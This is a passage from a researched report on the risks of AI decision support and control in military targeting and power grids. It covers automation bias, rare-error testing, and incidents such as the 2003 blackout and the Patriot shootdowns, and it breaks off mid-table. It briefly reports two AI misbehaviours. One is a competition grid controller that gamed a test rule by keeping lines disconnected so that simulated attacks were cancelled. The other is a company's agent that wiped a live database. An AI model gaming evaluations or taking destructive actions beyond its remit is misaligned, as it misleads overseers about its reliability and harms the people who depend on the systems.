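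MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting. The longer-term aim is a common network, so that individual units do not have to build their own tools. A shared network could make it easier to correct a fault everywhere at once, but many units may receive the same bad advice until someone finds the fault.

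The Department of War promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Its announcement does not describe the tests, the acceptable error rates or who will judge the results, so outsiders cannot check the promise. The omission is not evidence that testing is poor, because the department may have a detailed test plan that it has not published. The department also promised to deliver the capability on "aggressive timelines", which may leave less time for the long, repeated trials needed to detect rare errors.

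Officials also say Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But an agent that chooses which sources to search and which options to show affects the decision. If it finds 20 possible responses and presents three, the commander chooses from those three and may never learn why the agent dropped the others.

Opinions differ on how well current agents can do this work. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent had wiped a live database, and warned of confident agents that run without a log or a responsible human. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme said that many Pentagon offices were starting to use agents, that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge, and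 that governing them all would be nearly impossible. These are individual opinions, but the official's concern matters in practice because nobody can measure an agent's rate of rare errors without tracking its performance.

### Language models in control rooms

Infrastructure operators have so far been more cautious. In December 2025, CISA and its partners advised against letting language models make safety decisions, but their guidance leaves open how much a model may influence a person's decision.

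A model that summarises alarms can affect safety even though it makes no safety decisions. If 200 alarms arrive during a storm and the summary leaves out the one that matters, the operator may act as though it never sounded. If one summary in 1,000 omits an important alarm and a control room requests 100 summaries a day, this will happen about once every ten days. The operator would have to read the original list to notice the omission, and the summary was meant to save them from doing that.

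Language models that advise grid operators have only recently moved into trials, and public measurements of language models on grid-operation tasks are much scarcer than wargame results. Wargame results are a poor substitute because recommending a military threat is very different from reading a switching diagram. Useful measurements would include how often a model misstates an equipment limit, omits an important alarm or changes its advice when an operator repeats the question.

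Control rooms have an advantage over military headquarters because engineers can check much of the advice with physical calculations. Suppose a model drafts a plan to take a power line out of service. Conventional software can calculate the resulting flow on every other line and reject the plan if it would overload one. If 5% of drafts are unsafe and this check catches 98% of the unsafe ones, one draft in 1,000 is unsafe and undetected, or about one every 50 days at 20 drafts a day.

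The remaining cases are unlikely to be random. The calculation relies on a stored description of the network. If that description lists a line as available when a repair crew has disconnected it, the model and the checking software may both accept the same unsafe plan. The operator then sees a fluent explanation and a successful calculation that both depend on the false entry. An independent check would have to establish the line's actual state through an up-to-date sensor reading or a call to the crew.

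## Automated control and the spread of errors through networks

An automated controller acts without an operator, whereas bad advice from a language model takes effect only if an operator acts on it. Because power lines share their load, a controller's wrong action in one place can overload equipment far away. Researchers have developed neural networks that approximate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generation schedule within the grid's physical limits. They have also trained agents to redirect power by switching lines. Almost all the evidence about both methods comes from simulated grids.

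### Neural networks that approximate optimal power flow

Operators have to solve optimal power flow repeatedly as demand changes, and solving the exact equations is slow. A neural network can learn from thousands of solved examples to produce a schedule directly from the demand at each point. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, tested such networks on model grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The fastest was about 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver.

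One design predicts the voltage at every bus, and software computes the other quantities from these voltages. On the 300-bus grid, its schedules exceeded generators' power limits by 0.021 units on average, but by 3.80 units in the worst of 5,000 test cases. A unit in these test grids is normally 100 megawatts (MW), so these breaches were about 2 MW and 380 MW.

Physics can turn a small voltage error into a large error in current. The current in a line is roughly the voltage difference between its ends divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 units. A voltage error of just 0.01 units, or about 1%, then produces a current error of

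0.01 / 0.0002 = 50 units.

Their training formula penalised broken limits, but it averaged the penalties, so a large breach in one place might raise the average only slightly when thousands of other penalties were small or zero.

Giraud and colleagues point out that software can cut a generator's setting back to its limit. But if the schedule included 380 MW that the generator cannot supply, another generator has to supply it, which changes the flows on the lines between them. Operators cannot cap voltages or line flows as directly. A second design, which predicts generator settings and leaves the flows to conventional software, kept every generator within its power limits in the tests but overloaded some lines. The worst overload is on the 300-bus grid in the paper's results table but on the 118-bus grid in its text.

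The share of limits that a schedule respects can also be misleading. In *High-Fidelity Machine Learning Approximations of Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2020), a neural network satisfied between 98.3% and 100% of the limits of each type. If a grid has 1,000 limits, meeting 98.3% of them leaves 17 violated, and a single violation may be enough to disconnect a line.

Giraud and colleagues tested neural networks whose only input was the demand at each bus, which varied between 60% and 100% of its nominal level. Demand above that level, as in a freeze like the one in Texas in 2021, would be outside the training range. The loss of a line would not change the neural networks' input.

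### How one outage becomes a cascade

Suppose three equal lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 240 MW to a city. Each carries 80 MW, well within its rating. If one trips, its 80 MW divides equally between the other two:

80 + ½ × 80 = 120 MW.

Both are now overloaded by 20%. If one of them trips as well, the last line has to carry all 240 MW.

| Lines in service | Load per line, 240 MW in total | Load per line, 200 MW in total |
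|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 MW | 67 MW |
| 2 | 120 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | 240 MW | 200 MW |

The grid can carry at most 2 × 100 = 200 MW and still survive the loss of any one line. Grid operators plan for such a loss under the N−1 rule. At 240 MW the grid already breaks this rule, although no line is overloaded yet.

A model trained only on data from when all three lines were in service would have no examples of an overload at or below 300 MW, so during an outage it could classify 240 MW as safe with 60 MW to spare when the city is importing 40 MW too much. It would still score 100% if its developers tested it only on days without an outage.

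Real lines can usually tolerate a moderate overload for a short time. *HUGO* (2024) explains that Grid2Op, the simulator used for much of this research, disconnects a line after three consecutive time steps above its limit. With five-minute steps, operators would have roughly 15 minutes to reduce the city's load by 40 MW and keep the other 200 MW supplied. If they waited for another line to trip, the city could lose all 240 MW.

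### Agents that switch lines

Switching can relieve an overload by sending power along a different path. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, explain that this is usually cheaper than paying generators to change their output, because grids already have remotely controlled circuit breakers. Choosing a configuration is difficult because a single large substation can have more than 65,000 possible ones.

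Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives measurements from a simulated grid and chooses an action, and the simulator returns a numerical reward. Training then makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The French grid operator RTE developed Grid2Op, which became the basis for *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions that began in 2019. In these competitions, an agent must keep the simulated grid running for days or weeks, and a run ends early if the grid collapses.

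Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, combined a neural network with a search through simulated sequences of actions. On the smallest standard grid, which has 14 buses, their best agent survived an average of 98.43% of a 28-day run, compared with 10.5% for a controller that did nothing. This average measures time survived, not runs completed. If every failed run collapsed halfway through, about 3% of runs would end in a blackout.

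*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) tested standard learning methods on several grids. The table shows the highest average survival time, as a share of a month, among methods that switched lines. The simulated "opponent" disconnects lines at random, causing surprise outages.

| Simulated grid | Surprise outages | Best average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | No | 99% |
| 36 buses | Yes | 29% |
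| 118 buses | No | 19% |
| 118 buses, with batteries | Yes | 28% |

The drop from 99% to 29% cannot simply be attributed to the surprise outages, because the size of the grid changes too, and the agents did no better on the 118-bus grid without surprise outages. They also had only 48 hours of computing time for training, so the figures are not the best that learning could achieve.

An agent's success rate also depends on which line is out of service, and an average over all lines hides the difference. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) tested a simple rule-based agent on a grid with one line permanently out of service. The agent completed more than 96% of days when the missing line was on the high-voltage transmission side, but for most lines on the distribution side it failed on almost every day.

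Many agents also act too late to prepare for an outage. The agents in RL2Grid that used operators' rules stayed idle until a line reached 95% of its capacity. Those in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) started to act at 85% or 95%. In the three-line example, each line is at 80%, so all these agents would do nothing even though one fault would start a cascade. A better trigger would be the load that each line would carry after the worst single outage, which in this example is 120% of its capacity.

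### A controller that avoided the test's outages

The 2026 edition of the competition included unannounced outages on a 118-bus grid. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one entry, a controller that kept the grid running in 189 of 208 week-long final tests. The controller generated possible actions with conventional optimisation and simulated their effects ten minutes ahead, without using a learned decision rule.

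Part of the controller's success came from a rule of the competition. The simulated attacker could target 22 of the 186 lines, divided among three regions, and it cancelled an attack if any target line in the region was already out of service. The controller therefore kept one target line disconnected in each region. In 764 runs, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. On a real grid, keeping lines disconnected would not stop a storm from damaging others, and it would leave less spare capacity.

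The controller still completed 679 of the 764 runs without this tactic, compared with 706 with it, so most of its performance did not depend on the loophole. But even with 189 successes out of 208, the grid collapsed in about one week in eleven. The attacks were more frequent than most real outages, so this rate is not a forecast for a working grid, but performance good enough to win a competition is still far from what a control room needs.

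Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learned components and found no statistically detectable benefit. Some of these components predicted whether the grid would survive an outage several hours later, but they ranked a successful action above an unsuccessful one only 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zetto and colleagues likewise suggest that search and physical rules may contribute more than the learned policy. These findings are a reason to compare a learned controller with a good conventional one, not just with one that does nothing.

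### Common-cause failure

Operators often install a backup to protect against rare faults. If the main system and the backup each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. But if one in ten of the main system's failures comes from a fault that the backup shares, both fail about once in 10,000 uses, or 100 times as often. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a fault or a false assumption.

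A second computer running the same program helps if the first one loses power or a disk breaks. It doesn't protect against an input that the program handles incorrectly, because both computers will make the same error. Two copies of one AI model have this problem, and two different models trained on the same data may have it too.

When many companies use one vendor's model, the same error can occur across a region. Suppose nine grid operators each have a typical forecast error of 0.5 GW. If their errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical combined error is √9 × 0.5 = 1.5 GW. If all nine use one model and it makes the same error everywhere, the combined error is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 GW. An operator that was short of power and expected to buy it from its neighbours would find them short as well.

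An advantage of a shared model is that the vendor can collect rare cases from many customers and send a correction to all of them at once. But that correction can introduce a new fault, so operators have good reason to install it in stages and keep a simpler, separately built method available.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The software involved was conventional, not AI. According to the final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators received no warning of the failure and took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was in good condition.

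At 2:41 p.m. the server that ran the alarm program failed, and a backup automatically took over. But the alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the computers at 3:08 p.m., but this did not restore the alarms, and the technicians did not check with the control room that they were working.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major power lines in Ohio disconnected after touching trees. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated loads, so an automated agent that waited for 95% would not have acted before any of them failed. Each loss pushed more power onto other lines. Just before 4:06 p.m., a relay on another major line responded to the heavy load and low voltage as if they were a short circuit and disconnected the line. The cascade then spread far beyond Ohio within minutes.

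The Midwest grid coordinator's own software for estimating the state of the network lacked the correct status of a line. An analyst turned off its automatic runs to fix the problem and forgot to turn them back on. Outdated information about a second line then caused further problems, and the software was not fully working again until about two minutes before the cascade. The two organisations lost their view of the grid at the same time, for different reasons.

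The Task Force also blamed overgrown trees, inadequate planning and operators who did not recognise how serious the situation was, even after neighbouring companies phoned them. The alarm software's failure did not start the blackout, but it left operators less time to act. The inquiry estimated that cutting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the wider collapse. An AI tool that summarises alarms could cause similar harm if it stopped updating and left a reassuring summary on the screen.

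### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

The failure at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, also involved conventional software. Investigations by NATS (2023) and an independent panel for the Civil Aviation Authority (2024) traced it to one flight plan. The program that processed flight plans had handled more than 15 million since 2018. On 28 August 2023 it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris whose route included two waypoints with the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France.

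The program had to extract the part of the route that crossed UK airspace. It found where the aircraft would enter, but the original plan did not list the exact exit point, so the program searched for the next listed point after the exit. That point was DVL in France. The program found the first DVL in the plan, a different point in North Dakota with the same code, which put the exit from UK airspace before the entry.

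The program could not interpret this route, so it shut itself down to avoid sending unsafe data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also shut down. Both had stopped within 20 seconds. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, which was much slower, and NATS restricted the number of flights. Engineers restored automatic processing almost six hours after the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

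Shutting down was a reasonable response to data that might endanger aircraft, but it was too broad. If the program had set that one flight plan aside for a person and continued with the others, only one flight would have needed attention. The case also shows that ordinary experience reveals little about such faults. Testers would need about 45 million error-free trials, drawn at random from normal traffic, to show with 95% confidence that a failure was rarer than one in 15 million.

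A fault in a learned model might be harder to detect and trace. The flight-plan program stopped visibly, and engineers could eventually identify the search step that caused the failure. A neural network will usually return an answer even when it cannot process the input correctly. An identical backup will return the same answer, so comparing the two would make a wrong answer look more reliable.

### What relays and hard limits can contain

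Engineers can reasonably object that a power grid does not rely on AI for its basic protection. A protection relay measures conditions on a line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, regardless of a neural network's output. Other software can block a generator setting above the generator's limit or a switching action that would overload a line. If too little power is available, automatic equipment can disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Many AI errors would therefore cost money or interrupt power locally rather than cause a national blackout.

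This argument is strong when the error is local and shows up in a measurement that the protection uses, but weaker when the danger comes from a combination of actions that are each within their own limit. In the three-line example, every relay correctly disconnects its line to prevent damage, but the city still loses its supply because relays protect equipment, not customers.

Limits also cannot make up for a shortage of electricity. If a bad forecast leads operators to schedule too few power stations, automatic disconnection may prevent a collapse, but it will leave many customers without power. A limit on an AI system's actions also cannot correct a failure to act. For example, a controller that leaves all three lines at 80% breaks no limit before the first line trips.

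Protection equipment can itself have common-cause failures. On 25 February 2025, according to Power Magazine, a communication failure during routine troubleshooting at a Chilean substation disrupted the protection on both circuits of a major line. The relays disconnected the line while it was carrying about 1,800 MW. Other lines then failed, the grid split in two, and 98% of the population lost power. The two circuits were poor backups for each other because the protection on both depended on the communication channel. The source does not attribute the failure to AI.

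Independent protection is most useful when it has its own measurements, runs different logic and accounts for the state of the grid both before and after an outage. A limit that an AI system can change, or a check that uses the same false line status as the AI system, provides much less protection.

### Whether AI has caused a large outage

No official inquiry or operator appears to have publicly attributed a large power, water or air traffic outage to an AI system. Investigators and operators have given other explanations for the best-known recent blackouts. According to the International Energy Agency, Indonesia's state utility blamed the May 2025 blackout in Bali on a disruption in undersea cables, and the Czech grid operator blamed that country's July 2025 blackout on a fallen conductor. MIT's *3 questions shedding light why power grids go dark* reports that experts did not find any one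 technology to blame for the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

Lists of AI incidents can give a different impression because they use broader definitions. For example, the entry *AI Data Center Power Surge Threatens US Grid Stability and Consumer Costs* (2026) in the OECD's incident monitor concerns the electricity that data centres consume. The OECD classifies it as a hazard and says that the risk does not come from a malfunction or misuse of AI.

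The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because few of them run large grids. Forecasting tools are more common, but investigators may not be able to tell how a forecast affected a decision unless the operator kept the model's input data, its output and a record of how staff used that output. An AI error could also contribute to an outage without being its main cause, as the alarm software did in 2003. Gartner's announcement *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts such a shutdown by 2028 but gives neither a probability nor a method.

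## Why human reviewers miss rare errors

Often only a person can stop a wrong targeting recommendation or resupply plan, whereas a protection relay works whether or not anyone is watching. Rare errors are harder for people to catch because they tend to trust a machine that is usually right, overlook things they seldom find, and lose skills they no longer practise.

### Trusting advice that is usually right

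Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which someone follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Reviewers at Minab who expected Maven to flag stale records could have made an error of omission.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least familiarity with AI switched 19% of the time, those with moderate familiarity 29%, and the most familiar 22%. Horowitz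 and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

These figures measure reliance rather than error, because they also count switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, and after adjusting for differences such as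 age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when its testing was unfinished. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI system or a person.

This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. The two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the comparison group. The cadets were also students, not officers with years of service. Comparable experiments with grid operators are hard to find.

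Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Only about half the rounds contained correct advice, so the figure would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. It probably includes many people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to switch, so it may not indicate widespread distrust of AI.

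As evidence about rare errors, both experiments have one main weakness, which is that the advice was wrong about half the time. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. The cadets might therefore do worse with a tool that errs once in a thousand uses.

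Experienced professionals can also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI and were mostly correct. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

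A more accurate system can be safer overall even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system errs once in 100 uses and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so that one use in 500 ends in an undetected error. If engineers reduce the error rate to one in 1,000 but reviewers become less careful and catch only 40%, the rate of undetected errors falls to about one in 1,700. A safety estimate that still assumed reviewers catch 80% would be too low, at one in 5,000.

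People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output, so telling reviewers to distrust the machine is not a remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### Why people overlook rare targets

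People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they aren't relying on a machine. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

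The effect also occurs in skilled work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 scans as a separate set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%.

Part of the reason is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, which can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer notices a slightly odd feature in a satellite image, and this feature is ten times as common at sites with a wrong record as at sites with a correct one. If half the records are wrong, the odds that this record is wrong are 10 to 1, or 91%. If one record in 100 is wrong, the odds are

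10 × 1/99 ≈ 0.10,

which corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore approve the second record. But if missing a wrong record would do more than about ten times as much harm as an unnecessary check, the reviewer should stop and investigate. An organisation that judges reviewers mainly by how often they are right, or by how rarely they cause delays, encourages them to miss rare errors.

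The size of the effect in military or grid work is uncertain, because searching for a tool in a crowded picture, as the volunteers did in Wolfe's experiment, is different from judging whether a building has changed its use. However, errors in a good decision support system may be much rarer than the experiment's one-in-100 targets, so there is little reason to expect reviewers to do better than the volunteers.

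### Losing the skill to take over

A reviewer who rarely does a task by hand may no longer recognise a bad result. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Those tasks are closer than hand-flying to what a targeting officer or grid operator has to do when software fails.

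Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The decline suggests that doctors lost some skill within months. But the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to AI at random, so changes in workload or patients may explain part of the decline.

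Skill loss is especially dangerous when failures are rare because people get so little practice. If a forecasting tool fails badly once every five years, many operators will face their first failure after years without producing a forecast by hand.

### When four reviewers amount to one

Adding reviewers seems an obvious remedy. If four reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and their mistakes are independent, the share of errors that gets past all four is

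0.1⁴ = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Now suppose that in 5% of cases all four rely on the same false record and therefore all miss the error. The share that passes becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. That is 500 times as many.

Adding a fifth reviewer who uses the same record makes almost no difference, and neither does training the other four to be more careful. The table shows the effect of adding a reviewer who consults a different source, such as a recent image.

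| Reviewers | Share of errors that passes |
|---|---|
| Four, fully independent | 0.01% |
| Four, with a shared false record in 5% of cases | 5.01% |
| A fifth who uses the same record | 5.00% |
| A fifth with a separate source, who misses half of all errors | 2.5% |
| A fifth with a separate source, who misses 10% of errors | 0.5% |

A mediocre check that uses separate information helps far more here than an excellent one that doesn't. Reviewers who use different information can still influence each other. Suppose four reviewers work in sequence and check less carefully when they see earlier approvals, so that their miss rates are 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. About 1% of errors would pass all four, compared with 0.01% if each reviewer independently missed 10%.

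### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military examples are incidents involving the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Its software classified targets using rules that engineers had written rather than a learned model, so the incidents are evidence about how people supervise automation, but not about how AI makes errors.

Patriot's computers display their conclusions as icons on the operators' screen, as MIT Technology Review explained. The system also sends coded radio signals that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). A person has to order the launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system can fire unless someone stops it.

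In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.

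The Tornado's IFF equipment had stopped working. According to a press report preserved by the AI Incident Database, a power failure had also disabled the cockpit warning light, so the crew did not know. As the aircraft descended quickly towards its base, the Patriot software compared its flight path with the expected behaviour of an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and were broad enough to include a descending jet that did not answer IFF queries.

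The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The software indicated that a missile was heading for their radar, so waiting seemed dangerous. The British board of inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited what the crew could learn about nearby aircraft. If the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

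Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures. The inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment. That explanation is incomplete because the broad criteria and the crew's training allowed an ordinary equipment fault to become fatal.

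On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which attacked a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. Patriot crews faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With dozens of batteries monitoring the sky, the system had millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft. If there were three million such opportunities and one in a million led to a false missile warning, crews would have seen three false warnings and nine real ones. Even a tiny error rate per observation can therefore make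 a quarter of all warnings false.

SpaceNews reported that the board concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators should have had more control over the choice of targets. Highly automatic operation made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Iraq did not mount one. The board also found that crews could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. More control alone might not have stopped an operator from firing, because the operator would still have had only the same wrong icon to look at.

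The board wrote that the poor performance of combat identification was "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). A psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s later wrote for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

### How speed reduces checking

Software can produce recommendations faster than people can check them. Suppose a team has 1,000 minutes of reviewing time and 2% of proposed targets are wrong. Suppose also that every five minutes spent reviewing a wrong target halves the chance that the team misses the error, so that the chance of a miss after t minutes on that target is 0.5^(t/5).

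| Proposed targets | Minutes for each | Wrong targets | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 17.4 |

If halving the time spent checking each target doubles the share of errors reviewers miss, then doubling the number of targets from 100 to 200 in the same total review time quadruples the number of wrong targets approved, because there are twice as many errors and reviewers miss twice the share of them. The assumed effect of halving the time is invented, but the number of wrong targets approved will grow faster than the number of targets whenever shorter checks catch a smaller share of errors.

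Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that cannot pass legislation, held the hearing. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

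Their warning fits the Patriot inquiries, but it is expert opinion, not a measurement. Public accounts of the Iran war do not include how long reviewers spent on each target, and early reports about review times can be wrong. The commission's record includes a 2024 article about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people as targets. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds per target were probably incorrect, and that the decisions reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

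If software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from an hour to five minutes, commanders could spend the 55 minutes saved on verifying it. They lose that extra verification when they use all the saved time to strike more targets.

### What helps people catch errors

People catch more errors when they have practised with failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some wrong diagnoses in training checked later recommendations more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that the software could fail, though the training did not eliminate the risk of missing an error.

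Practice can also reduce the prevalence effect. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to make people report more rare targets failed, but short retraining sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. The benefit lasted into later periods with rare targets and no feedback. A targeting staff or control room could run similar sessions with known errors, including ones that look ordinary.

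Reviewers also do better when they have to think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction may reject the safer version. The participants were making decisions about meals, without the pressure they would face in a military headquarters.

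The evidence for independent information is more direct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question AI outputs and verify them independently. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help only if the source were independent of the AI's input. The old database entry for the school in Minab was a non-AI source, and checking the recommendation against it would have reinforced the mistake.

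The evidence supports human oversight in which reviewers have a separate source of information, enough time to consult it, regular practice with realistic failures and the authority to stop a decision. There is little evidence that requiring a signature or adding reviewers who look at the same screen helps. When reviewers have only a minute to decide, most of these conditions have to be in place beforehand, through narrower firing rules, better sensor links and training on false alarms.

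Supervisors can also look for signs that review has become a formality. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. Suppose a system errs once in 100 recommendations and a reviewer approves 500 in a row. The chance that all 500 were correct is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%, so the reviewer has almost certainly missed something. But if the system errs once in 10,000 recommendations, that chance is 95%, and the same record is almost no evidence of how carefully the reviewer checks. Supervisors would have to plant known errors to find out.

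## Why passing a test says little about rare failures

Reviewers miss many rare errors, so it would be better to find them before anyone relies on the system. Developers and buyers usually try to do this by running the system on a set of cases and counting the failures. Finding rare failures this way takes many more cases than most people expect, and even a very large test supports a conclusion only under conditions that AI systems often don't meet.

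### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each case, and one failure does not affect the next. The probability that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no failures can reject any value of p that would have made this result very unlikely, which by convention means less than 5%. The largest p they cannot reject is the one for which

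(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Setting this to 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 successes in a row, the system may still fail in 1% of cases. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same number, and 46,000 for 99% confidence.

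If the system fails once during the test, more trials are needed to support the same limit on its failure rate. With n independent trials and a failure probability of p per trial, the probability of seeing at most one failure is approximately e^(−np)(1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is about 4.74.

| Failures in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
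|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
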